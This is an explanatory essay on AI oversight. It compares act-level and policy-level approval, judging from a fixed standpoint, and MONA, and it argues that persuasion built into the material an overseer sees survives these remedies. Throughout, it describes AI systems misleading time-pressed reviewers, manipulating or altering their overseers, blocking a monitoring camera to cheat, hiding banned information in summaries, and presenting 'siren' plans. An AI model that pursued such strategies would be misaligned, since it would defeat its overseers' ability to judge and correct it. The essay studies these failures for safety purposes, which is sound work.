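# Persuasion inside the material an AI overseer judges, and why approving whole policies does not remove it

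## Overseers, approval and the difference between judging acts and judging policies

Developers train many AI systems on approval. A person, or a program that imitates people's judgments, marks a system's outputs as good or bad, and training makes the approved kind of output more common. An output can look good to the judge without being good, and a system trained this way can gain from producing such outputs. One proposed remedy is to judge the system's whole way of behaving at once, from a point of view the system cannot change.

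Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set up a task that makes a useful running example. An assistant receives a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 English words), a question about it and two possible answers. It picks one and writes an argument for its choice. A reviewer who also has the passage then has three minutes to accept or reject the answer. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read perhaps a fifth of the passage, so the argument matters a good deal. One question was whether redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read, could improve the publications overall or would bring publishers more money. The assistant chose the second answer, which was wrong, and supported it with quotations full of economic statistics. A reviewer accepted the answer and cited those statistics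 as the reason.

In the experiment, an automatic score decided what the developer rewarded, and the reviewers tested the result. Suppose the reviewer's verdict also decided the rewards. The reviewer would then be the *overseer*, the person, group or model whose judgment decides which behaviour training rewards or selects. Paul Christiano uses the word this way in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. The assistant's *policy* is the full rule that maps each situation it may meet to what it does there. Here, that means the answer it would pick and the argument it would write for every passage and question. A policy can be pictured as a giant lookup table with an output for every input, as in a comment under Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

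The *displayed material* is everything the overseer sees when judging. Here it consists of the passage, the question, the two options, the assistant's choice and its argument, and only the last two come from the assistant. In other arrangements it might include evidence that the system selected, or a description of the system's policy. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, which must be established independently of the output being judged. For these passages, three to five readers determined it without seeing the assistant's argument. They had no time limit, so they could read everything, though they could still be wrong.

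### How approval becomes a training signal

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a language model that can already follow a user's questions. The rest goes in three steps:

1. People rate or compare the model's outputs.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings, so that it can give any piece of text a score.
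3. The first model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Developers use a reward model because human reviewers are too slow and expensive to read every answer that training generates. As Lambert points out, the model's score is at best a stand-in for what the developer wants. RLHF is also only one part of present-day training. Where a program can check an answer, as it often can in mathematics, developers can reward answers that pass the check instead of relying on anybody's opinion. They still use RLHF where quality is hard to specify, which is also where a judge has the least to check an answer against.

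Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, how a person short of time rates it, and what score it earns in training. The training score can differ from the human rating, and the human rating can be wrong. Reviewers overlook subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their ratings picks up the same weaknesses.

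One of the two gaps is more serious than the other. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a score that counted citations, legal jargon and words. The score rose while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model's text grew until it hit the length limit, which left no room for an answer in the required form. That score was hand-made and crude, and anyone looking for a yes or a no would notice that the answer was missing. A system is harder to catch when it exploits a weakness that the reward model learned from people, because the person checking has the same weakness.

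A numerical example shows how a score can rise while quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three possible outputs with true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and spurious appeal of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reward gives acceptability a weight of 0.6 and spurious appeal a weight of 0.4, so the outputs score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst output narrowly scores highest. Training multiplies each output's starting frequency by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller λ means training pushes harder towards high scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the untrained model produces the three outputs 50%, 49% and 1% of the time.

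| Training pressure | Share of the worst output | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.05) | 3% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Strong (λ = 0.002) | over 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate training helps because it mostly moves the model from the second output to the first. Strong training moves it to the third. A developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement even after training had stopped helping.

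Experiments have produced the same curve. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes work by Gao and colleagues in which the trained model's score from the reward model used in training kept rising as it moved away from its starting point, while its score from a stronger reward model, standing in for real quality, peaked and then fell. Collecting fresh ratings and retraining the reward model slows this divergence, though according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) each further round helps less.

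None of this makes decline inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that if a score overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and choosing the highest scorer does no harm. Whether errors do harm depends on which outputs they favour. In the reviewing case, the worrying errors are those that favour a wrong answer with a good argument.

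### Rating an answer and rating a rule

An overseer who scores single actions or outputs gives *act-level approval*. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes the basic arrangement, in which the overseer scores the agent for its action and the agent chooses the action to maximise that score. RLHF is also act-level because each score attaches to one output, even though training changes the whole policy. *MONA* (2025) introduces another act-level method, which relies on the overseer's foresight about where an action leads instead of letting the system learn from the eventual outcome.

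That reliance has drawbacks. In chess, a person can think that castling is the best move and separately want to win the game. A system that follows the person's opinion of the move plays only as well as that opinion allows. Systems of this type have only as much foresight as their users, according to Arbital's *Act based agents*. An overseer may also rate an action highly because they have misunderstood it.

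*Policy-level approval* means the overseer scores the whole policy, across all the situations the system may encounter. In the reviewing case, the overseer would ask whether it is a good rule to answer every question on every passage the way this assistant does, instead of whether this answer about journals is right.

The same person can answer the two questions differently. Suppose the assistant is free to admit doubt, and the passage does not settle the question. One version of the assistant says so, and another picks an answer and argues for it firmly. A reviewer who sees a single output may well prefer the firm one, because it at least looks helpful. The same reviewer, choosing a rule for ten thousand passages, has a reason to prefer the version that admits doubt, since the firm version will argue for many wrong answers. But a whole policy is harder to inspect than one answer, which a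 reviewer can check against its passage. Nobody can read a lookup table with an entry for every passage that might arrive. The overseer has to judge the policy from a description, a summary or a sample of its outputs, and whatever they look at becomes the displayed material.

### Judging from a fixed standpoint

Choosing a policy in advance can also give a different result from choosing each act when its moment comes. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* has the standard example. An always truthful predictor, which can tell what people would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. The value of the same policy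 has changed because the person evaluating it now has evidence of how the coin landed.

An *updateless* agent sticks with the first calculation. It picks the policy with the highest expected value under a fixed prior (the probabilities it held before the evidence came in) and does not revise that choice when evidence arrives. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts this with the more usual theories, which pick the best act by the beliefs held at the moment of acting. People disagree about whether the player ought to pay. The name can mislead, because an updateless agent does respond to what it observes. Its policy can prescribe one act on heads and another on tails, or different answers for different passages, but the prior used to evaluate policies stays fixed.

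The same idea applies when one party judges another's policy. A *fixed standpoint* is a set of beliefs and values that the overseer uses to judge a policy and that stays the same whatever the policy would later do to the overseer. Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) proposes judging an AI's policy from the human's perspective in this way, much as an updateless agent judges policies by its own prior. For the reviewing assistant, the overseer would use today's beliefs and values to judge how well the assistant's rule would do in every situation it covers, including any in which the assistant would have changed the reviewer's mind about what counts as a good answer.

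The coin game specifies the probabilities and payoffs, but with a real assistant someone has to estimate how often its arguments support true answers and how much harm the false ones do. An overseer normally forms such estimates by reading something.

### Two routes to undeserved approval

A system can win approval it has not earned by *altering the judge*, that is, changing the overseer's later beliefs, values or scoring process. Over months of use, an assistant might lead its reviewer to trust anything that contains a statistic. It might also tamper with the software that records the scores. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), gives the blunter example of a plan to brainwash the human.

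The other route is *embedded persuasion*, in which the displayed material raises the overseer's estimate of quality without a matching rise in quality. In the example about journals, the quotations made a wrong answer look right without changing the reviewer's standards or desire for correct answers. The condition about quality matters because an explanation that helps a reviewer recognise a correct answer also raises the estimate, and there is nothing wrong with that. The definition does not require any intention on the system's part. If outputs with a certain kind of argument score well, training makes that kind of argument more common, whether or not the system represents the reviewer as someone to fool.

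A rough way to tell the routes apart is to imagine replacing the reviewer with an equally able one who has never dealt with the assistant. If the approval depended on months of working on the first reviewer, it should disappear, but if it depended on the quotations, it may well remain, since the new reviewer reads the same ones. Real cases can mix the two, because an argument that persuades a reviewer today may leave a habit of trust that affects tomorrow's scores, in which case persuasion embedded in the material has also changed the judge.

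Policy-level approval from a fixed standpoint is meant to block the first route, because it gives the system no credit for any later effect on the overseer's mind. It is unclear how much it helps against the second, where the influence is in the material the overseer uses to judge the policy. Experiments such as the one by Wen and colleagues address this only indirectly, because their reviewers judged single outputs rather than approving or rejecting whole policies.

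## The manipulation that a fixed standpoint does remove

The way to stop a system from altering the judge is to score each plan with the judge as it stands now, before the plan has changed anything. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski makes this move twice, first for a machine's scoring function and then for a human judge. Steven Byrnes restated the argument in March 2026, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, as four steps:

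1. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, will edit the function so that it gives high numbers.
2. An agent that evaluates its plans with the present utility function has no such motive. The edited function would give higher numbers later, but the present one gives the plan to edit it a low score.
3. An agent that maximises a human's evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human.
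4. An agent that evaluates its plans with the present human has no such motive either. The present human, whom nobody has brainwashed yet, gives the brainwashing plan a low score.

Demski calls the first failure the easy problem of wireheading and the third the hard problem. Wireheading means getting hold of the reward signal directly instead of doing the work that should earn it. According to Byrnes, Demski credits the trick in step 2 to Daniel Dewey (2011), who credits Nick Hay (2005). The two essays differ slightly on step 4. Demski's agents seek approval for individual actions, while Byrnes has the present human judge whole plans. In both cases, the agent gains nothing from the approval of a human it has changed.

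Developers could try to punish tampering instead, but they cannot list every trick in advance. Demski imagines a system that learns from examples what bridge-building looks like. It could satisfy its own classifier by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Developers can add that trick to the examples of what not to do, but a system that keeps improving will find new ones while the classifier stays the same. Removing the incentive to tamper also covers tricks nobody has thought of.

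Byrnes thinks people sometimes do something like step 4. Someone who admires an honest friend may badly want that friend's good opinion but dislike the idea of winning it by deceit, because they imagine what the friend, not yet fooled, would think of the plan. Byrnes concedes that other motives can outweigh this dislike. The analogy is some evidence that a capable mind can work this way, but not that it would do so reliably.

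### Two plans and two judges

Suppose the reviewing assistant has two plans for the coming year. Under plan A, it writes honest arguments and leaves the reviewer's standards alone. Under plan B, it gradually teaches the reviewer to enjoy statistics for their own sake, then supplies many of them.

| Plan | Score from the present reviewer | Score from the later reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A: honest arguments | 6 | 6 |
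| B: change the reviewer's tastes | 1 | 10 |

An assistant that maximises the later score picks B, by 10 to 6. From the fixed standpoint A wins, by 6 to 1. (The 1 assumes that the present reviewer knows what B involves; persuasion aimed at that reviewer could raise it.)

The assistant's incentive to choose B also depends on how persuasive it is. Suppose B changes the reviewer with probability p, and later scores 10 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Its expected later score is 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p, which exceeds A's 6 when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. An assistant that is bad at influencing people would choose A under either arrangement, so a developer who tested only unpersuasive systems might see no difference between the two. From the fixed standpoint, B is worth 1 whatever p is, so becoming more persuasive gives the assistant no new reason to choose it.

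A penalty for B would need to exceed four points. Someone would also have to impose it, but the later reviewer likes what B has produced.

### Choosing by the human's own beliefs

*Policy Alignment* expresses the fixed standpoint as a formula. Demski first called the idea "policy approval" and dropped the name partly because it sounded too much like approval-directed agents, which are a separate proposal. Let e be everything the robot knows at some moment, a₁, a₂ and so on the actions open to it, and s a complete state of the world. In state e, the robot should take the action aᵢ that maximises

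Σₛ P_H(s | the robot takes aᵢ when in e) × U_H(s)

where P_H stands for the human's probabilities and U_H for the human's utilities. To apply it, take one action and imagine that the robot has the rule "do this whenever you are in e". Work out how likely the human thinks each possible world is, given that rule. Multiply each probability by how much the human values that world, add up the results, and then do the same for the other actions.

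The probabilities are conditional on the robot having the rule but not on e having occurred, so the human judges the rule without first learning the evidence that triggers it. This resembles updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps its prior fixed to avoid conflict between its earlier and later selves. Demski uses the same method to avoid conflict between the robot and the human.

In the formula, any change plan B would make to the human's tastes is part of s, and the present human can count it as a harm. The sum doesn't include the changed human's utilities, so pleasing the changed human adds nothing to it.

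The formula fills in the policy one entry at a time. An overseer might prefer to choose all the entries together, because the best action in one situation can depend on what the robot does in another. Demski sets this difference aside.

Demski's essay mainly argues against a rival design, in which an AI learns what people value and then pursues it using its own beliefs. Manipulation was not the main concern. Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it works and −20 if it fails, and there is no time to investigate. The AI thinks the plan has a 95% chance of working, and the people it serves think it has a 30% chance. The plan's expected value is 8.5 by the AI's beliefs and −11 by theirs. An AI built on the rival design would go ahead, while a policy-aligned AI would use the people's beliefs and reject the plan.

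An AI judged this way can still act on knowledge its owner lacks, if the owner trusts it. A commenter asked about an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but cannot explain how it knows them. Demski replied that the answer depends on how reliable the human thinks the AI is. Someone who trusts its beliefs about lotteries will favour the rule "buy the ticket whenever you know the numbers" without knowing the numbers. Here judging the rule is clearly better than judging the act, because any particular ticket looks like a waste of money to the human.

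Of the difficulties Demski raises, the most serious for present purposes is that the policy is too big. The evidence e may be an enormous stream of data, parts of which no human could interpret, and the human's probabilities may not cover the possibilities that matter. The AI would have to work with a compact representation of its policy, such as a computer program. This does not satisfy Demski, because a program can also be beyond human understanding, and nobody has said what it would mean to represent a policy correctly in terms a human can follow.

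Byrnes raises two related problems, also following Demski. The first is that an AI might need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned model would have to stand in for the human, and the model could be wrong. *Stable Pointers to Value II* gives an example of how this happens. If people label examples of bridges, the hypothesis "a bridge is whatever these people labelled as a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and more labels cannot rule it out. A model of the overseer might similarly learn what gets a good mark instead of what is good. The second problem is that the human may not know enough to judge a plan. If a plan depends on nanotechnology that the present human has never heard of, even an accurate model of that human cannot usefully evaluate it.

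### Approving one step at a time

Act-level approval can remove much of the same motive without requiring anyone to understand a whole policy. In Christiano's Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, the agent chooses by predicting how its overseer would rate each action after considering it at length. In one version, the agent learns from examples, and the overseer occasionally enters a rating for one of its past actions. A clever enough agent would work out that the rating is whatever the overseer later enters. Christiano argues that it would still not try to manipulate the entry, because it compares the ratings it predicts for its actions and does not plan to bring about higher ones. He thought this version was promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

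Hugh's standpoint can also change without Arthur's influence, since thinking about a question for a very long time might change what Hugh cares about. Christiano therefore prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, which gives Hugh's values less time to drift.

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, so an early step that corrupts a later evaluation gets credit for the inflated result. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The team proved that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but no incentive to control later states or rewards.

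One test of the method used a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and should push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the round when it detects a box going in. Each box adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so the agent can nearly double its score by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. The approval signal was the calculated value each move would have for an agent that behaved as intended.

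Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the results for a neural-network agent, taken from the data that the original team released, and adds a new test with a less perfect overseer:

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did what the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, with calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

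The contrast between the first two rows is very clear, but the calculated approval already contained the right behaviour, an advantage that nobody overseeing a real system has. In the third row, Heath replaced the calculated approval with two trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The absence of cheating there is weak evidence, because an agent that seldom completes the task may have learned too little to cheat. This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work.

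MONA also needs approval that does not depend on the action's outcome. In another of the team's experiments, a language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances approvingly and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. MONA prevented this when another language model rated the summaries. The hints came back when the team instead passed each summary to a frozen decision-maker and used the quality of its decision as the approval, because hints that improved the decision still earned higher approval.

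Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not prevent bad behaviour that pays off within a single step, such as sycophancy, where a model tells people what they already believe. The agent still has an incentive to make a rater think that an action will turn out well. It may also perform worse, because it will not learn strategies that work for reasons no overseer can see. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

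MONA also doesn't hold the overseer completely fixed. Whoever oversees a step supplies the approval for it, so if their standards have drifted for some other reason, training follows the new standards. But the agent no longer gets credit for causing drift.

An overseer can restore that credit by accident. In episode 43 of the AXRP podcast, Filan asked David Lindner, a co-author of MONA, about a version of this worry that came from Richard Ngo. Filan imagined an AI that makes chemicals, one of which would leave its overseer woozy and generous with approval. If the overseer foresees that approval and treats it as a good sign, the AI earns approval now for a manipulation that has not happened yet. In the example above, the present reviewer would be giving plan B a 10 because the later reviewer will. Lindner accepted that the scenario works, but doubted that many people would foresee the high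 rating and miss the bad way it came about. He agreed that a prediction market might well do so if some traders could see that a plan would score well and had no reason to say why. An overseer therefore has to ask whether they want what the plan would do, not whether they will be pleased with it later.

### What the overseer looks at

Oesterheld's result on approval-directed agents in Newcomb's problem also depends on when the overseer looks, though it has nothing to do with manipulation. In this problem, a player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, and otherwise left it empty.

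Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The closed box is already full or empty, so taking both always gains an extra $1,000.

An agent and its overseer may disagree about which decision theory is right. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made and scores that, the agent chooses according to its own theory. If the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the payoff, the agent chooses what the overseer's theory recommends. An evidential overseer will score one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so even an agent that reasons causally takes one box to get the higher score. With a causal overseer, even an evidential agent takes both boxes.

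An overseer who wants their own reasoning to govern the agent should therefore score the agent before seeing the consequences, as MONA also requires. Oesterheld notes that this makes the score less accurate and may slow learning. The proof covers a single decision, which can be a choice of policy, and assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. That is a strong assumption when the agent has read a long passage and the reviewer has spent three minutes on it.

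How Hugh scores actions also matters. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can avoid this by rating actions by what was best given the risk, or by rating a wrong crossing far lower than needless caution.

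### The cost of trusting one moment

We have assumed so far that the present overseer is the right person to ask. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model people whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI does, and compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. The fixed standpoint is closest to the rule they call initial reward, which judges every step by the preferences the person had at the start.

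One of their examples shows why the rule is attractive. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If the AI counts each step by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone over any period of three steps or more. Under his original preferences, the best policy is to leave him alone.

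Suppose Bob is already a believer when the AI arrives. Under the same rule, the AI should keep him that way, and win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Updating the standpoint now and then may not help, because if Bob is still a believer, he will ask for more of the same.

The other main example is harder for the remedy to handle. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, and an AI could supply the motivation he lacks. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, at −10 for every step that it lasts. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. It changes his preferences, even though the new ones count for nothing in its score, because the change comes with what the earlier Derek wanted. A fixed standpoint removes the reward for changing the judge to get a better verdict. It does not stop an AI from changing people in pursuit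 of another goal, and the later self can end up arbitrarily unhappy with the result.

Christiano replies to worries about lock-in that approval-directed agents commit to very little in advance. When something unforeseen happens, the agent does what the overseer would most approve of, and it can help correct its own design or improve its overseer. In Christiano's view, the overseer may change while the overseer's values stay the same. That helps if they do, but if the values change too, each update can bring in whatever influence the AI has had since the last one, which is close to Carroll and colleagues' point about Bob.

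Another reply keeps the standpoint fixed but includes in it the human's views on how to treat later arguments and changes. Demski points out that a policy chosen by a fixed prior can still respond to new arguments, because the human may want the AI to act differently if a good argument turns up. A fixed standpoint can also favour changes in the human. Suppose a plan C would teach the reviewer enough statistics to spot weak arguments. A reviewer who cares only about this year's answers might give it 4, and A would win. One who also wants to become a better judge might give it 8, while B still gets 1. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures such wishes about one's own future preferences only indirectly, and suggest that expressing them explicitly would help to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. This seems to me the better reply, though it requires the reviewer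 to know in advance which changes they would welcome, which is a lot to expect. Demski was also unsure whether anyone's current beliefs should be fixed permanently.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would like it at least as much as having the AI do nothing. Among those policies, it should choose one that no other policy improves on for every version. This avoids favouring one moment over another. But in Bob's case the only policy that passes is to do nothing, so a developer who wants the AI to be of any use may still have to decide which version's preferences come first.

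## Why persuasion in the judged material survives: the argument and its premises

An overseer whose beliefs and values stay fixed can still approve a bad policy, because they judge it from the material they are shown. Let D be that material and V the overseer's way of estimating quality from it, so that the policy's approval is V(D). A system that alters the overseer replaces V with a more generous function. A fixed standpoint prevents this because the overseer always uses the present V, but it does not constrain D. A policy that comes with better-looking material therefore gets higher approval from the same V.

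The reviewing assistant's earlier options were plan A, honest arguments, and plan B, which changes the reviewer's tastes. From here on, plan C no longer means the statistics lessons. In the new plan C, the assistant skims each passage, picks whichever answer is easier to defend and supports it with quotations that sound decisive. It proposes this plan to the reviewer with a two-page description and twenty sample arguments, all from passages where it happened to be right. A reviewer who fully understood plan C would score it 2, but today's reviewer, relying on the description and the samples, estimates 8.

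| Plan | Present reviewer's estimate | Score the present reviewer would give on full understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A: honest arguments | 6 | 6 |
| B: change the reviewer's tastes | 1 | 1 |
| C: persuasive presentation | 8 | 2 |

C wins if the present reviewer's estimate decides, even though the reviewer's own values favour A by four points. C does not change those values, and a fresh reviewer would probably also estimate 8.

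Persuasive skill is also rewarded again. B was worth 1 from the fixed standpoint, however good the assistant was at changing people, but the estimate of C's worth depends on how well the assistant writes. If the presentation adds b points to C's true worth of 2, C's estimate exceeds A's once b is greater than 4.

The same trick can raise plan B's score. The reviewer gives B a 1 because they know what it involves, but they might well give it a 7 if the description called it "adapting to the reader's preferences" and left out the rest. So a fixed standpoint protects the overseer from later manipulation only if they can foresee it from the material they are shown.

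Christiano raises much the same worry in *In defense of maximization*. The action with the highest approval may be one that the overseer misunderstands, expecting impossibly good results from it. The most persuasive argument may exploit human fallibility instead of making an honest case. In an extreme case, merely viewing a proposal could compromise the overseer's computer and with it the approval signal. Christiano concedes that an agent that maximises approval looks for such failures. He is less worried than this suggests, partly because the overseer approves actions, not their consequences. That helps against rigged outcomes but not against persuasive text, which under plan C is part of the action.

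### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The overseer judges the policy from a sample or a description, not from the whole of it.
2. The system shapes that material.
3. The overseer's estimate responds to features of the material other than quality.
4. Training or selection favours policies with high estimates.

If all four premises hold, selection rewards those other features as well as quality. It doesn't necessarily pick a bad policy every time, because quality may still count for more.

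One could reject premise 1 by appealing to a better overseer. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines the value of an action as the extent to which the human operator would consider it good "upon reflection". In the limit, the overseer would understand what a policy does in every situation and everything that follows from it. For that overseer, D is the entire policy and V(D) is its true worth, so C gets its 2 and the argument fails.

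Nobody can employ such an overseer, and a stand-in trained on the judgments of ordinary people would probably give C its 8 again. Christiano notes that a formal version would also need definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". Showing an ordinary person more of the policy doesn't help much either. The full lookup table for plan C contains every argument the assistant would ever write, so a reviewer who somehow read it all would have read a great deal of persuasion. The compact representation *Policy Alignment* suggests may be no easier to understand.

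The overseer has more control over premise 2. They can refuse the twenty chosen samples, draw fifty passages at random and read what the assistant writes about each. This should expose a good part of plan C, since some of the fifty answers will be wrong. But the reviewer still has to notice the errors, and the assistant wrote the arguments that accompany them. In the example about open-access journals, a single ordinary output misled the reviewer, though no one had selected examples to flatter the assistant.

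Premise 2 also assumes less than it seems to. It requires only that the material differ from one policy to another, which it must if the overseer is to learn anything from it. The system doesn't have to design the material with the overseer in mind, because among many policies, some will make a better impression than they deserve by accident.

One could object to premise 3 that people learn to discount a confident tone, or that the errors raise every policy's estimate equally and so don't change the ranking. The second objection doesn't hold in the table, where presentation adds six points to C and none to A. Discounting helps when the reviewer knows which feature to discount and by how much, but a blanket discount on confidence also lowers the score of an assistant that is confident because it has read the passage. How well real reviewers discount is an empirical question, and the experiments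 with RLHF are relevant to it.

Premise 4 is the easiest for a developer to change, because nobody has to choose the policy with the highest estimate. The benefit of not choosing it depends on how much harm the search does.

### What searching does to the estimate

Suppose that n policies are equally good and that the overseer's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The overseer picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error falls below x, the chance that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ, which determines the average size of the largest error. The middle column below gives this average in standard deviations. The last column gives the chance that at least one of the n candidates resembles plan C, under the separate assumption that one policy in every thousand does.

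| Candidates | How far the overseer overrates the winner, on average | Chance of at least one plan like C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 63% |

If a thousand plans all deserve a 6 and the overseer's estimates have a standard deviation of one point, the winner's estimate averages about 9.2. The overseer is unbiased about each plan and no plan involves deceit, so the inflation comes entirely from picking the highest estimate.

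Error of this kind is fairly benign. When all the plans are equally good, the only harm in picking an overrated one is disappointment. When quality varies, searching still helps. If true quality is normally distributed too, and varies as much as the error does, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average plan is real. An overseer who knows how many candidates there were can also subtract the expected inflation from the winner's score.

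Plan C does more harm because it combines a large error with low quality. If no honest plan scores above 8, the overseer picks a plan like C whenever one is among the candidates, and the last column shows how quickly that becomes likely. A rate of one in a thousand may be too low for a system that generates proposals by aiming at V.

Stuart Armstrong described an extreme version of this in 2014. In his scenario, people have confined a superintelligent, malicious AI so that it can only choose which future worlds to show them, each with a plan for bringing it about. If they inspect a world and approve it, the plan goes ahead exactly as described. The AI would look for what Armstrong called a siren world, one that inspectors find irresistible and that hides terrible suffering where they will not look. It could hide the suffering because the inspectors' tests, however ingenious, are far simpler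 than a world.

Armstrong then removes the AI from the argument. Siren worlds exist among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them, so an unrestricted search for the world that best passes inspection could find one. It could also find a "marketing world", which hides no special evil but is optimized entirely to impress the inspector.

Armstrong compares a world of independent, happy people with a world of puppets whose controller can make them display anything. If the makers of both worlds know the test in advance, the controller can get the higher score. Armstrong uses this comparison to answer the objection that good worlds should outnumber those that only look good, since it is easier to be happy than to fake happiness. Extra layers of inspection don't solve the problem. If a world has to pass a summary, then an automated check, then a brief look by a person, the search will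 favour worlds that do well at all three.

His remedy is to search less. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no siren world, but also no world worth having, and he guessed that finding a good one might take at least a trillion. He suggested taking any world that is good enough, or limiting the choice to something like 25 yes-or-no decisions, which allow about 33 million combinations. Critics asked why a narrower search should contain a better proportion of good worlds. The proportion need not improve, as long as the search is large enough to include a good world and too small to include a siren. If one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren, a random search of 10¹¹⁰ worlds should find about ten billion acceptable ones, with a one in ten billion chance of including a siren.

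This is a good reply to premise 4 if harmful persuasive options are much rarer than good ones and nothing in the search targets the inspector. Armstrong states the second condition explicitly. We can't safely assume either condition for the reviewing assistant. A reviewer who accepts the first plan that scores at least 6 will take whichever of A or C turns up first, and training on approval makes C turn up more often.

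### Agents that want a good verdict

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers should not build agents whose aim is a high evaluation. In his example, a mother who wants her son to work hard at school could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would evaluate as working hard. If he cares about her evaluations, he has a reason to study her blind spots, and the cleverer he is, the more of them he can use. A boy who cares about the work might mislead her by accident, but he isn't looking for ways to do it.

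The problem arises even without tampering. If the evaluator were imaginary, such as Albert Einstein after thinking about the plan for a while, the agent would still look for plans that Einstein would overrate. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train an evaluator secure against an agent as intelligent as the one it judges, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was reasonably smarter than the agent. He counted approval-directed agents among the designs to abandon, at least where an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English. He expected the problem to be mild with a small menu of actions, but the assistant's written arguments are clearly rich enough for his objection to apply.

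Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that such errors matter, but not that they are a particular problem for evaluators. Whoever teaches the boy to love hard work may also get it slightly wrong. He might come to love difficulty for its own sake, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. To prevent this, whoever trains him has to judge his plans correctly along the way, which is more or less the ability that a secure evaluator needs. Shah added that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent cannot exploit its remaining errors.

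Turner answered that slightly wrong values are less dangerous than a slightly wrong evaluator, because an agent does not look for flaws in its own values. Shah did not think this was enough, because if training accidentally rewards pictures of diamonds, the agent may end up wanting pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them as hard as it would have pursued real ones. They did not settle the matter. In a parallel exchange, Shah and another participant more or less agreed that it was not obvious which design was more promising, and that a way to read the system's internal reasons for its plans might help with either.

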